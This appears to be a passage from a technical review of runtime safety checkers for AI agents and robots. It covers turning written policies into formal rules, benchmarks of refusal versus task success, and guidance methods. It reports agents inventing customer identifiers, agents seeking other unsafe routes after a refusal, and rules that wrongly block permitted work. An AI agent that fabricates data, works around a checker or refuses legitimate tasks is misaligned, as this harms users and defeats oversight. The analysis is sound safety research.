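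A *vacuous* rule has a condition that can never hold, so it never refuses anything. In one rule set, the condition "the recipient is unknown" checked an input called "recipient", but the email tool's input is named "recipients". The condition was therefore false for every email, which made it trivially true that the checker refused every email that met it. Five of the six links between rules and tools in that set had a fault of this kind, and 7.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.3 per cent with no rules.

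The opposite fault is a rule that refuses everything. The shop's written rules require the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. A language model turned this into a formal rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look users up, until the agent had authenticated the user, so no conversation could have got past authentication. A safety proof would not reveal the mistake, since a checker that refuses every action is sound.

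### How often translations are right

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck, because language models got only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations right on one benchmark. Both figures come from a single study, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o got the lower score without solved examples, and Gemma 2 27B got the higher one after extra training on the task.

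Each model read a description of a planning task, such as turning every stack of blocks upside down, and wrote the objects, the starting position and the goal in PDDL, the standard language for planning software. A program converted this answer and the correct one into graphs, added every fact that the goals implied, and tested whether the graphs matched. Answers that expressed the same task differently still counted as correct. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1 per cent were valid PDDL and 94.4 per cent described a task that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the right task. Some errors were matters of form, since the models often declared object types in two domains that did not use them.

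Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding "Very Low", their lowest rating, which they give to seven of their nine main claims. The rating means that the true figure is likely to be substantially different, as is the case for newer models. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave three models about 60 Planetarium problems each and let them revise their answers up to twice after automatic checks. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

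| Model | Without a solved example | With one solved example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 |

The 2024 figures are therefore out of date for the best models, though the new test was easier in one respect. Its problems contained about 18 facts on average, while four-fifths of those in the original collection contain more than 40. A model that gets 60 out of 60 answers right could also still have an error rate of up to about 5 per cent. When tasks also involved time or quantities, no model matched the reference answer in more than 25 per cent of cases, although an answer can differ from the reference and still be right.

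Planning problems are also an imperfect guide to safety rules. Rosa and colleagues note that much of the wording in their benchmark is already close to the formal version, which is rarely true of a company's rule book.

The published results are worse for temporal logic, which is closer to what a checker needs. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid formulas in 93.7 per cent of cases, but only 27.8 per cent had the intended meaning. The figure for GPT-4o with five examples was 14.7 per cent. The comparison included no model as recent as GPT-5.5, so current models may do much better.

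Much of the difficulty is in matching words to parts of the system. "Never enter the loading bay" has a simple structure, "always not p", but the translator also has to match p to the right zone of the warehouse. *GinSign* (2025) reports that two earlier translators got the logical structure right in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. One of them, Lang2LTL, was right in only 39 to 74 per cent when each term also had to refer to the right part of the system.

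Language models also miss some hazards when they write rules. According to Yu and colleagues, rules that a model wrote for robots in the AgentSpec project had a precision of 95.6 per cent and a recall of 71.0 per cent, so nearly everything they flagged was hazardous, but they missed more than a quarter of the hazards.

### From written rules to a gate

NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues presented in October 2026, turns an organisation's written rules into a *gate*, a safety checker for tool calls. It works in four steps:

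1. *Parse.* Ordinary software divides the document into clauses.
2. *Extract.* A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It can't write code. It can only choose a condition from a fixed list and name the tools to which the condition applies. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. *Resolve.* Ordinary software repairs or rejects faulty candidates and keeps those that most of the five attempts produced.
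4. *Materialise.* The software writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report on every repair and rejection.

For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool if the reservation is in basic economy. When the agent calls this tool, the gate looks up the cabin class in the results of earlier tool calls. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so it ignores any claim by the agent that the user has approved something.

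The third step needs no theorem prover. It uses the list of tools and their inputs, together with two tables that a person prepares in advance. One shows which inputs each condition reads, and the other shows which tools can change whether it holds. Yu and colleagues applied NOMOS to the airline and shop rules in τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, and found these faults:

| Fault | Example | Airline | Shop |
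|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | No log-in until the user has logged in | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for reading data | The user must approve a flight-status lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an input that the tool lacks | An insurance condition on the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can satisfy the condition | Authentication where no tool authenticates | 5 | 0 |
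| The rule covers all tools without good reason | A compensation rule on every tool | 11 | 2 |
| Faulty candidates | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

After removing duplicates, NOMOS kept ten rules for the airline and five for the shop. To see what the checks contributed, Yu and colleagues switched them all off for another batch of candidate rules. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five shop rules could not work. A larger language model still produced an airline rule that would have refused every call, because it required authentication that no tool could provide.

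Without a gate, 66.3 per cent of the airline agent's calls that changed data broke the written rules. The finished gate cut this to 2.6 per cent. For the shop, the figure fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of rules that they had written by hand.

### What the checks miss

A rule can pass all these checks and still mean the opposite of what its authors intended. A telephone company's rules required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS produced a rule that refused payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. The same condition correctly blocked the agent from reactivating a phone line while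 a bill was overdue, and would have refused none of the 44 reactivation calls.

Replaying recordings reveals when a rule refuses harmless actions, but not when a rule is missing. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline's document and eight of the twelve in the shop's. Of the 40 violations that the shop's gate let through, 21 involved two clauses for which it had no rule. The static checks look for deadlocks within one rule at a time, so they can also miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

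Comparing a formal rule with a hand-written one can miss a mistake that both contain. The basic economy rule refuses every use of the tool for changing flights, so it also blocks cabin upgrades, which the airline allows if the customer keeps the same flights. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake. When Yu and colleagues ran both sets of rules on the recorded airline conversations, the hand-written rules agreed with all 228 refusals, including the wrong ones. The researchers found the mistake only when they compared individual refusals with the full document and the conversations.

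Sometimes the document itself is ambiguous. The airline requires explicit confirmation before any action that changes a booking, but it is unclear whether one "yes" from a customer can cover two changes that the agent has announced together. The unguarded agent broke the rules in 66.3 per cent of its calls if each change needs its own "yes", and in 36.8 per cent if one "yes" covers both. Software can find this ambiguity, but only the airline can decide which reading applies.

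### Ways to validate a specification

There are several ways to test whether a rule matches its authors' intention, and each asks something different of the people involved.

| Method | What a person who knows the domain must do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Show counterexamples | Judge whether the rule treats a case correctly | Cases that the software never generates |
| Find cases where two drafts disagree | Decide which draft is right about each case | Mistakes that both drafts share |
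| Translate the rule back into plain language | Compare the description with the intention | Mistakes in the description |
| Prove expected consequences | List what ought to follow from the rules | Consequences that nobody lists |

All four need someone who knows the domain, but that person doesn't have to be able to read formulas. Only checks for faults such as contradictions and vacuous conditions can be done without a domain expert, and passing them is weak evidence that a formula is right. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* tests, 86.2 per cent of the formulas were valid, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8 per cent were right, so at least 58 per cent passed all three checks and still had the wrong meaning.

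A second language model can do some of the judging. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that writes Cedar rules, uses ordinary software to check them for contradictions, and uses a language model to judge whether they match the instructions. But in Rosa and colleagues' study, a GPT-4.1-mini judge agreed with human reviewers in only 13 of 24 cases. It accepted three of the seven wrong answers and rejected eight of the 17 right ones. A stronger model would probably do better, but it could still make the same mistake as the model that wrote the rule.

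Looking for disagreements between drafts makes good use of an expert's time. Software could ask someone at the airline, "The customer has said yes to cancelling two bookings. May the agent cancel both?" The answer would settle which draft to keep. But the drafts must use the same terms. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) notes that two formulas may use different names for the same thing, which leaves no shared model for comparing them. The study therefore used a language model to judge whether the meanings matched.

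Translation back into plain language is useful only if it is exact. Suppose a rule lets staff open any file whose name begins with "report". A language model might describe this as access to reports, and the reviewer would not learn that the rule also covers a file called "reporters-home-addresses". Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain access rules fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. Their tool derives an exact description of the permitted requests and has a language model simplify it. It then measures how closely the two descriptions match, and shows the exact one if they differ too much. When people reviewed changes to access rules, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39 to 93 per cent.

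Proving expected consequences works best when the person who lists them did not write the rules. Sistla and colleagues prove consequences of this kind in Lean. For the shop, trying to prove that every customer who gives the right details can log in would have exposed the authentication deadlock, and trying to prove that no refund goes to a new card would have exposed the missing refund rule.

Clearer wording at the start also helps, and ARIA plans elicitation tools to encourage it. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests whether contracts comply with company rules, adding explicit conditions to vague wording raised accuracy from 76.1 to 84.4 per cent.

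### Whether anyone can specify harm

All these methods assume that the people writing a rule could recognise a correct one if they saw it. Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no complete specification exists for a concept such as "harm", which medicine has not finished defining after millennia of work.

Young puts the argument in terms of information theory. Let O be the true answer to whether a case is harmful, and S the specification's answer. The *entropy* H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the true answer is. The *mutual information* I(O; S) measures how much of this uncertainty disappears once the specification has given its answer. Young's theorem states that for any ambiguous concept that lies outside the system,

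I(O; S) < H(O).

If half of all cases are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. A rule that is right in 90 per cent of both harmful and harmless cases removes about 0.53 bits, which leaves 0.47.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The standard result behind it, the data processing inequality, shows only that the left side can't be greater than the right. The left side is strictly smaller only if the specification omits something that matters to harm. This is plausible in medicine, where two patients with identical records may want different things, but it is not true of the car at the cliff. Whether d will fall below zero varies from case to case, so it has entropy, yet a rule applied afterwards to an accurate measurement of d gives the right answer every time.

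Young also suggests I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. It would be a poor measure, because any rule from which the truth can be worked out scores 100 per cent, even one that reverses every verdict.

Young also shows that deciding whether a set of ambiguous terms has any consistent interpretation is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Twenty terms with two meanings each have about a million combinations. Software often solves much larger problems of this type, so NP-completeness seems a weaker objection than the incompleteness of "harm".

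A safety checker does not need a complete definition of harm, because it is allowed to refuse harmless actions. A hospital could let an agent change drug doses only within a range that all its specialists consider safe, and send every other case to a doctor. The specialists would not have to agree on the difficult cases. This works if the range is wide enough to be useful. But for an agent that advises strangers on any subject, there may be very little that everyone agrees is harmless.

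Another reply is that people can specify safety for a whole system even when they can't do so for its components. Nobody can write a formula for which images show a pedestrian, so a car's detector has no complete specification. But "the car never hits a pedestrian" is a clear requirement, and engineers can use it to work out how accurate the detector has to be. This reply works well when the harm is a physical event that people can recognise. It helps much less when a system gives advice or decides who gets a loan, because "the system never harms a customer" is just as vague as "this answer is harmless".

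Young would add physical limits on speed, force and reach, which hold whatever the software does. Such limits are easy to state and hard to get around. They can't prevent all harm, since even a slow robot arm can knock over a vase, but they limit how much damage a mistake can do. For payments, a spending cap that the bank enforces would serve the same purpose.

### Who answers for a mistaken rule

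Suppose a language model drafts the basic economy rule, an airline employee approves it, and the safety checker then blocks a legitimate upgrade. The model can't compensate the customer, so a person or an organisation has to take responsibility for the mistake.

The employee does not deserve all the blame. NOMOS stores the original sentence with each rule, but a reviewer who compared "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" with the formal version would probably have found nothing wrong. Vatsa and colleagues' result also suggests that reviewers miss many errors when they have no exact description of what a rule permits, so an approval given without one is weak evidence that the rule is right.

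The airline should answer to the customer, because it chose to let the agent act and could have tested the rules first. Responsibility within the airline and among its suppliers should depend on who could have prevented the mistake. Only the airline could have decided whether one "yes" covers two changes. The software supplier should have caught a rule that blocks its own log-in, since a routine check can find it. The employee can fairly answer for cases they saw and judged. If the airline keeps a record of those cases, it can later find out whether the employee misjudged the cabin upgrade or never saw it.

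## Does refusing unsafe actions lead to tasks done safely?

Even a checker that has correct information about the state and applies the right rule can keep an agent from finishing its task. Kim and colleagues' lidar robot, for example, was safe with its shield but rarely reached its target. Users want *safe success*, meaning that the agent completes the task correctly without breaking any rules.

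Researchers have to measure task completion and safety in the same runs. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, the agents completed 93.7 per cent of runs, but 70.7 per cent of the completed runs were unsafe.

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested whether refusals lead to safe success. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. It can look up and change records, and must follow written rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. A task counts as completed if the database ends in the right state. It counts as safely completed if the run also contains no violation. The researchers compared three designs:

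- *Tool-Calling* is a single language model whose actions take effect at once.
- *Triad* uses the same model as planner, actor and verifier. The verifier judges each proposed action by general criteria.
- *Triad-Safety* also gives the verifier the company's rules.

After a refusal, the actor receives the verifier's reason and can try again. It has three attempts, and the third takes effect even if the verifier refuses it. The models were GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which are small by current standards. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and, after the slash, the percentage completed safely, from 2,970 runs.

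| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

Safe success was below 5 per cent in eleven of the twelve settings, although the verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions. The 94 per cent is a share of proposals, not runs, so three refusals in a row count as three interceptions even though the last proposal then takes effect.

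Most violations came from invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the search and the agent completed the task. GPT-OSS-20B made up identifiers in 93.7 per cent of its shop runs. A verifier would probably not have stopped that search, because it was instructed to approve every tool that looks up a customer. The 94 per cent figure must exclude most such cases, because including them would imply thousands more refusals than the roughly 2,500 in the whole study. Much of the problem was therefore in what the verifier was supposed to check. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed rule that refuses any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session.

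Agents also recovered badly from refusals. After nearly 85 per cent of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and repeated itself or stalled. In the 28 runs with three refusals in a row, the verifier returned the same reason each time. In a separate test on the shop tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased completion only from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent, and raising it to 80 brought no further gain. Sah and colleagues conclude that the models could not work out a permitted way to continue.

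But the refusals did less damage than the term "verifier tax" suggests. Agents completed 18.7 per cent of tasks in runs with refusals and no tool errors, compared with 21.3 per cent in runs with neither. Agents also rarely completed tasks safely even without a verifier, so refusals could not have reduced safe completions by much. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, as designs with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as those without one.

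Few studies support this finding. Dantas and colleagues extend it to enforcement systems in general, but rely on measurements from τ-bench. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, also supports it. On that benchmark, a guard reduced unsafe completions from 37.8 to 33.3 per cent, but safe success stayed at 62.2 per cent. In the simulated price negotiations of *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), by contrast, agents recovered from a refusal and reached a valid agreement in 42 of 50 cases.

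### What a refusal tells the agent

Refusing an action can even help an agent complete more tasks. If it wrongly changes a booking, it may be unable to restore the old one, and the task fails. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), Yu and colleagues report that four hand-written gates blocking such changes raised GPT-4o-mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested how much explaining a refusal affects task completion. Their checker applies rules written in Lean to τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telephone company. Five Qwen models completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without the checker. They completed 68.9 per cent when refusals stated only that the tool call had not gone through, and 70.9 per cent when refusals also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.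 The latter result was not significantly lower than the result without the checker.

The hints also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less. The share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent. This share cannot come close to 100 per cent, since many refused actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, should not happen at all.

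*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and suggests the next call. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the refusal includes the rule and the exact distance check to run first. The shield finds this step by solving a game like the one for the motorboat, but it also marks the actions that bring the task closer to completion. It blocks the agent from finishing until it has met every duty, such as making the booking. This partly enforces a liveness property, although the shield gives up after a set number of calls.

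The model Gemma 4 attempted each task in one group five times. Without a guard, it succeeded every time on 51 per cent of the tasks. With the guard Mentor, it did so on 72 per cent, and with three other guards, which offer less guidance, on 62, 47 and 28 per cent. Anand and colleagues found that agents under those three guards often kept repeating blocked calls.

### Guiding the whole procedure

Some mistakes happen before there is anything for a checker to refuse. A telephone company may require its agent to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and then check that the fix worked. An agent that skips the diagnosis has already broken the procedure, even if every later change to the account is harmless. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove in *POLICYGUIDE* that even a perfect verifier can guarantee a valid procedure only if it acts before every step at which the agent could first go wrong.

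PolicyGuide therefore follows the whole conversation. Before use, a language model turns the company's rules into a flow chart in which each step has a condition. Whenever the customer writes, a second model works out how far each request has progressed and tells the agent which step comes next. The table shows the percentage of τ²-bench tasks that GPT 5.4 completed in all four attempts. The guard on single calls is an earlier system by the same researchers.

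| | Airline | Shop | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0 | 59.6 | 19.3 |
| Guard on single calls | 58.0 | 60.5 | 20.2 |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0 | 61.4 | 61.4 |

The average rose from 42 per cent without a guard to 62 per cent with PolicyGuide. Nearly all of the advantage over the older guard came from the telephone company, where more than half of the requirements specify an order of steps. The gain in the shop was not statistically significant. These figures depend on the final result and so do not fully measure safe success, so Kang and colleagues also checked the order of steps in 160 telephone-company runs. The agent reached the right result by a valid procedure in 17.5 per cent of runs without a guard, 13.1 per cent with the older guard and 56.2 per cent with PolicyGuide.

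Giving the agent the flow chart without the second model did not work nearly as well. On a smaller set of tasks, the success rate rose only from 25.0 to 32.5 per cent for the telephone company and fell from 57.5 to 35.0 per cent for the shop. The agent seems to need something outside itself to track its progress.

However, PolicyGuide is not a sound checker. A language model judges whether each step is complete, and the system blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent can get the change through by immediately repeating the call.

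Soteria combines guidance with a strict monitor, which kept every run within the formal rules. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees the remaining steps of its plan and can look for another branch. He et al. report that task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best alternative in every combination of model and benchmark. This is better evidence than PolicyGuide's that agents can do useful work under strict enforcement, at least where people have checked the rules and the agent can plan in advance.

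### Preparing a robot for the filter

A robot can't process an explanation in the middle of a movement. Its filter changes the movement, and the policy must continue from wherever the arm ends up. If all the policy's training examples followed the direct path, it may not produce suitable actions from there.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this on a real arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, always with an obstacle blocking the direct path. They trained two existing robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. Fifty were ordinary demonstrations, and the other 150 were either more ordinary ones, varied paths without obstacles in the way, or several ways round an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of 20 runs in which the arm completed the task without a collision.

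| Demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Ways round an obstacle | Yes | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

The filter prevented every collision in all of these tests, so the last three rows differ only in how often the robot finished the task. Training could not replace the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in only 80 per cent of runs after training on varied paths and 65 per cent after training on ways round an obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent.

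Huang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple inequality. Let D₀ measure how much the states in ordinary demonstrations differ from those the robot meets under the filter, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap), and let D₁ measure the same for varied demonstrations. If a share β of the data is varied, the difference for the whole set is at most

(1 − β)D₀ + βD₁.

This is less than D₀ whenever D₁ < D₀. With D₀ = 1.6, D₁ = 1.0 and β = 0.75, it is at most 1.15. The argument treats the states visited under the filter as fixed, but retraining the policy changes which states the robot visits. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the inequality. They cover only two tabletop tasks, but the improvement is large and appears with both policies.

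### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues had already compared the three ways of altering actions on two small control tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated drone steady in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, ten training runs each, and gave all three methods the same set of verified states. Every protected agent stayed safe, while unprotected agents still broke the limits even after their training had levelled off.

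On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Because projection tends to stop at the edge of the verified set, it often left the drone with few actions at the next step. Small numerical errors could also make projection's optimisation problem impossible to solve. Masking worked well when the agent chose from a short list of actions, but gave mixed results when actions could take any value in a range.

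Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the checker changed an action improved learning further. With the penalty, agents protected by replacement or projection earned more reward than the average unprotected agent. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other settings an agent might learn to avoid the penalty without doing the task. This was unlikely in their tasks, because keeping a drone steady is both the goal and most of what safety requires. The goal and safety conflict more when a robot has an obstacle in its path.

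Later experiments also show that all three methods can keep a system safe. Prebet and colleagues' motorway network never crashed with replacement or masking, and Huang and colleagues' robot arm hit nothing with a form of projection. It is less clear which method works best. Anand and colleagues compared written advice alone with advice plus masking, which removes forbidden calls from the options as a language model writes. On bank and healthcare tasks, all four models did better with advice alone. On other tasks, adding masking helped Llama 3.1, an older model that often failed to follow the advice. None of these experiments repeats the comparison under the original conditions or tests the penalty.

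### The fallback and the explanation belong in the specification

Designers of software agents have to decide what happens if the agent keeps proposing forbidden actions. This choice is easy to overlook because a refused call changes nothing. Sah and colleagues' system eventually allows a forbidden action, so it would be unsound even with a perfect verifier. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allows a limited number of retries, then blocks the call permanently and passes the full history to a person. This is safer if someone is available to respond.

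Handing a case over to a person can also be the correct result. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer asked for a refund and insisted the booking was only ten hours old, but the records showed otherwise. After the verifier blocked the refund, the agent explained the rule and transferred the customer to a member of staff. The benchmark counted this as a success.

The explanation of a refusal needs as much care as the rule. It should name the missing step but must not reveal confidential information. In one version of the price negotiations, the seller's agent gets feedback on a refused offer, but the feedback hides the buyer's price limit. An explanation may also help an agent get around the rule. Dantas and colleagues report that agents sometimes look for other unsafe routes after a direct violation fails, so the checker has to judge the revised action as strictly as the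 first.

Software can sometimes correct a refused call itself. Sankar and colleagues searched for small changes that would make a refused call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. For 252 recorded refusals that concerned the details of a call, they found a provably permitted version of 88, typically in two milliseconds. The proof shows only that the rules allow the new call, so someone still has to decide which changes preserve what the user wanted.

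The people who write the rules also have to make sure there is a permitted way to finish the task. If the rules forbid every booking, explaining a refusal won't help an agent book a trip. In another test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change anything. The share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

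A better fallback can solve part of this problem without loosening the rule. Yu and colleagues' payment rule for a bank's agent also blocks a genuine bill if the payee's account number appears only in the bill. The gate can't distinguish such a bill from a forged one, but the user may be able to, so the fallback could show them the account number and ask whether to pay.
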